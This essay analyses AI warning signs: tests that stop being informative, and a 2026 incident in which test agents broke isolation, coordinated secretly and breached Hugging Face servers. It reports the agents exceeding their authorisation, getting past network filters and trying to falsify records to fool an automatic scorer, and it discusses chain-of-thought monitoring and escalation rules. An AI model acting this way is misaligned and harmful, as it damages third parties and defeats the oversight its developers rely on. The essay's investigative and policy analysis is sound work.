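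Anthropic changed its response to such thresholds in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but its new safety policy dropped that pledge for when it has no significant lead over its competitors. The change is defensible, because a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But Anthropic's response to a dangerous test result now depends partly on its rivals' progress, which tests of its own models can't measure. If every developer adopted the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race.

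Companies sometimes pause without such a pledge. In August Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber tests of its models and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, after finding that its models had broken into real organisations during tests.

### Indicators that wear out

A test stops being informative once every new model passes it. If safe and dangerous models both score 100 percent, a perfect score has a likelihood ratio of 1. ExploitBench is no longer informative for Astra, and the flaws in the test that replaces it will probably end up in the training data of later models.

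The same thing has happened to one of the best-known measures of general ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. It calls this the model's time horizon. In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its tasks could not give reliable measurements above that level. Analysts can still see that models are improving, but they cannot tell from this measure how quickly. They need longer tasks, and a task that takes a skilled person several weeks is expensive to write and check.

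Other indicators lose value because of what models learn, such as how to recognise a test. Developers also look for signs of trouble in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. This reasoning is among their best sources, as decrypted messages were for wartime codebreakers. It is useful only while it is readable and matches what the model does next, and training can make it less readable or weaken that match.

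This wear makes the tests less likely to reveal an increase in how dangerous models are, but it is not itself evidence of one. Developers therefore have to keep replacing their indicators and notice when an old one has stopped working.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit software flaws. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and, to measure their full ability, turned off some of their usual safeguards. The agents reached the internet anyway, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of software. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, which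 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

People at OpenAI had seen some warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on a shared software service in May, although they were supposed to work separately. Later that month an internal team noticed the messages and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced a security alert to the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the shared service had crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

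Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. According to SecurityBrief UK, its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, connected several signals that pointed to an intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, after they had set off another alert by attacking its internal systems.

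Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the signs before the breach as missed warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response. The failure resembles the one before September 11, when people in different offices each had part of the evidence.

### Did any indicator cover it?

OpenAI's cyber threshold measured the right ability, but it could not warn of the breach. It measured how dangerous a model would be if it attacked someone, but staff needed to know whether the agents were attacking someone at that moment. The security tool monitored for this and raised an alert two weeks before the break-in.

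OpenAI does not explain why the staff on call let the test continue. One likely reason is that signs of hacking are normal in a hacking test. Suppose, with invented figures, that an alert appears in 90 percent of escapes by agents. On an ordinary office network, it also appears on 1 percent of days when nothing is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 90, and an alert raises a 1 percent suspicion of an escape to about 48 percent. During hacking tests, the alert might appear on 60 percent of days when nothing is wrong. The ratio is then 1.5, and the suspicion rises only to about 1.5 percent. Egypt's yearly exercises had made troop movements uninformative in the same way before the 1973 war.

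Two other signs were much rarer in normal tests. Agents that were supposed to be isolated were writing to each other, and agents that had not been given internet access were using the internet. Staff had observed both by the end of May, but OpenAI had no protocol requiring them to escalate either. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

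The company is now writing such a protocol. Signs that will require escalation include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around restrictions. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of OpenAI's most advanced models during training and testing. Previously, the company concentrated on models its staff used for coding. Responders have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot.

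This reverses the burden of proof that applied in June, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it should stop. It suits cases where a false alarm wastes a few hours of computing. It may be harder to maintain if alerts become frequent, because a team that has stopped 50 harmless experiments will be under pressure to ignore the next alert. OpenAI calculates that the new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI made the calculation knowing what to look for, and the rate of false alarms matters as much as early warning.

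### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is based on six days at OpenAI's offices, about 1,300 records of individual agents, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.

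OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, and roughly 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections, but this rarely changed what they did. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the idea. The investigators found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

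The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks most of them mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their records to check how they had obtained an answer, so they studied ways of falsifying those records, and about 7 percent of the records contained small, successful trials of this. The investigators found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, as opposed to automatic systems.

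If METR is right, the incident is more worrying, because an agent that falsifies evidence for an automatic judge might also do so for a monitor. But METR based its estimate of motives on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The investigation had other limits. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the quality of its safeguards and its own response. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that some of its drafting decisions took into account that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its conclusions. The records were so long that the team had to leave most of the reading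 to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators note that it would have been hard to tell if that model had misled them.

### Growing danger or a faulty test?

The mildest interpretation is that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks in a badly secured environment. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those may have no solution. The unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also lacked the instructions and filters that customers' versions have. When OpenAI added its usual instructions and software in a later experiment, the tendency to attack surrounding systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required several unusual conditions at once. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira,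 a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Astra's results support this view. OpenAI built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring this result is depends on how many tests OpenAI ran and how closely they resemble the situations in which Astra will work.

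On the more alarming interpretation, the faulty test revealed a tendency that training had already created. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden systems more often as the training of the main research model went on, and that they sometimes earned rewards for it, which in this kind of training makes the behaviour more common. The agents' own scores do not easily explain why some volunteered for experiments to get information for the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chance of passing. Together, the agents reached goals that METR thinks none could have reached alone. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing.

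Both interpretations could be true, because a bad set-up can expose a real tendency, but they lead to different predictions. If the set-up was the main cause, repairing the tasks and the network should end the problem. If training was the main cause, agents should find new ways around restrictions in other settings. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its network controls, an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The incident supports the second interpretation, but only modestly, because it involved just one more gap in a filter.

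Customers also give AI agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, and broken tools and missing files are common in ordinary work. Since customers' tasks may be no better designed, the strongest reason to think customers are safer is the additional safeguards.

### The responses up to October

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the breach. It kept a larger training run on hold until August 28, by which time it had introduced new security requirements. The September incident led to a wider pause. According to the Press Trust of India, the company had announced by September 25 that it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools until it had better safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. A few days later, The Wall Street Journal reported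 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Governments moved more cautiously. Axios reports that in late August Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and that other states asked the company to preserve documents. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. An auditor with full access would help with the problem of developers judging their own tests, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

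The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the industry. Press reports say the investigation began before OpenAI had disclosed its part in the breach, which suggests it was not a response to the breach. On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". None of these steps placed a binding federal limit on AI development.

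### Can a warning shot work?

Many people who worry about AI expect governments to act only after a warning shot. Some advocates of an immediate halt to the race for superintelligence think waiting for one is a poor plan, and in 2026 they proposed eight conditions an event would have to meet to produce an effective response. The breach of July 2026 meets some of them.

| Condition | July 2026 |
|---|---|
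| The event actually happens | Met |
| It comes early enough to act on | Probably met, though nobody knows how much time remains |
| It makes a strong impression | Weak, with no reported injuries and little for the public to see |
| It happens suddenly | Partly met; the news broke within days, but the signs dated from May |
| It surprises people | Partly met; agents had escaped from tests before |
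| People attribute it to AI | Met; both companies said so within a week |
| It turns people against further AI development | Mixed; there were pauses and investigations, but no binding limits |
| A suitable policy is ready | Partly met; proposals for incident reporting and outside audits already existed |

The advocates applied their conditions to several imagined disasters and found a reason each might not work as a warning. Investigators might never establish that AI had helped to create the germ behind a pandemic. If AI helped attackers shut down a power grid, governments might respond by buying more AI for defence. The advocates concluded that governments should act now because there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response.

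Their point about defence fits July 2026 quite well. One of the lessons in OpenAI's report is that organisations need "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". The advice is sensible, particularly as Hugging Face had used AI to catch the intruders, but it also treats a reason for caution about AI as a reason to use more of it.

One criticism of the list is that it counts an event as a success only if it leads to restraints on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restriction, would count better defences as a good outcome. Others think accidents are valuable mainly for the details that investigations give engineers, as with air crashes. By that standard, the events of July 2026 were useful because they led to two detailed public reports on how the agents misbehaved.

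A deeper objection is that "warning shot" describes a conclusion that people draw from an event. Some observers call the July breach a warning, while others call it a bug that engineers have now fixed, and each side can cite the same report. This is another reason to agree in advance, as Bommasani and colleagues suggested, which evidence will trigger which response.

### What past disasters led to

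Disasters have sometimes led quickly to international agreements. A nuclear reactor at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union, exploded on April 26, 1986. Two days later workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation, and within five months governments had negotiated two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 had led to no treaty.

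Comparing these accidents with the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggests that agreements are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments have compatible interests, a solution is available, and a trusted international body already exists. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency had the experts and legal staff to draft treaties, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The harm from Three Mile Island stayed within one country, but the American nuclear industry responded by setting up an institute to inspect its own plants, and operators around the world copied that model after Chernobyl.

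These conditions are plausible, but they come from a handful of famous cases whose outcomes were already known, so they work better as a checklist than as a basis for prediction. In July 2026 the cause was clear, but the visible harm fell on a few companies, and no international body had a role in AI like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency in nuclear power. The closest thing to an international result was a channel for discussing AI incidents, which the United States announced on September 25 after talks with China. The main practical lesson from the comparison is that governments can set up such channels and train inspectors before a disaster.

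### Acting without a warning shot

Another group thinks that a warning shot is unnecessary as well as unreliable. Concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026 without a mass-casualty event, and job losses might increase it further. On this view, most people would care about the danger but have not paid attention to it, so explaining it to them could be enough. Politicians also have a personal reason to act, because an AI catastrophe could kill them too, and they may come to see it as they see a possible war. With most other dangers, they could wait for a disaster because their own lives were not at stake.

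One objection is that abstract forecasts seldom change people's minds. COVID-19 supports this objection, since leaders had heard about pandemics for years, were personally at risk from one, and still prepared badly. One reply is that vivid scenarios and smaller incidents can make a danger feel real without anyone dying. The July breach may have helped in this way, though its effect is hard to separate from that of other events in 2026.

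Those who hold this view often point to nuclear weapons, which governments took seriously before anyone had exploded one. The example shows that leaders can act on a theory, but Britain and the United States acted by building the bomb, because they feared Germany would build it first. After the war both superpowers said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on the terms. A government that becomes convinced that advanced AI is extremely powerful might likewise decide to build it before its rivals do.
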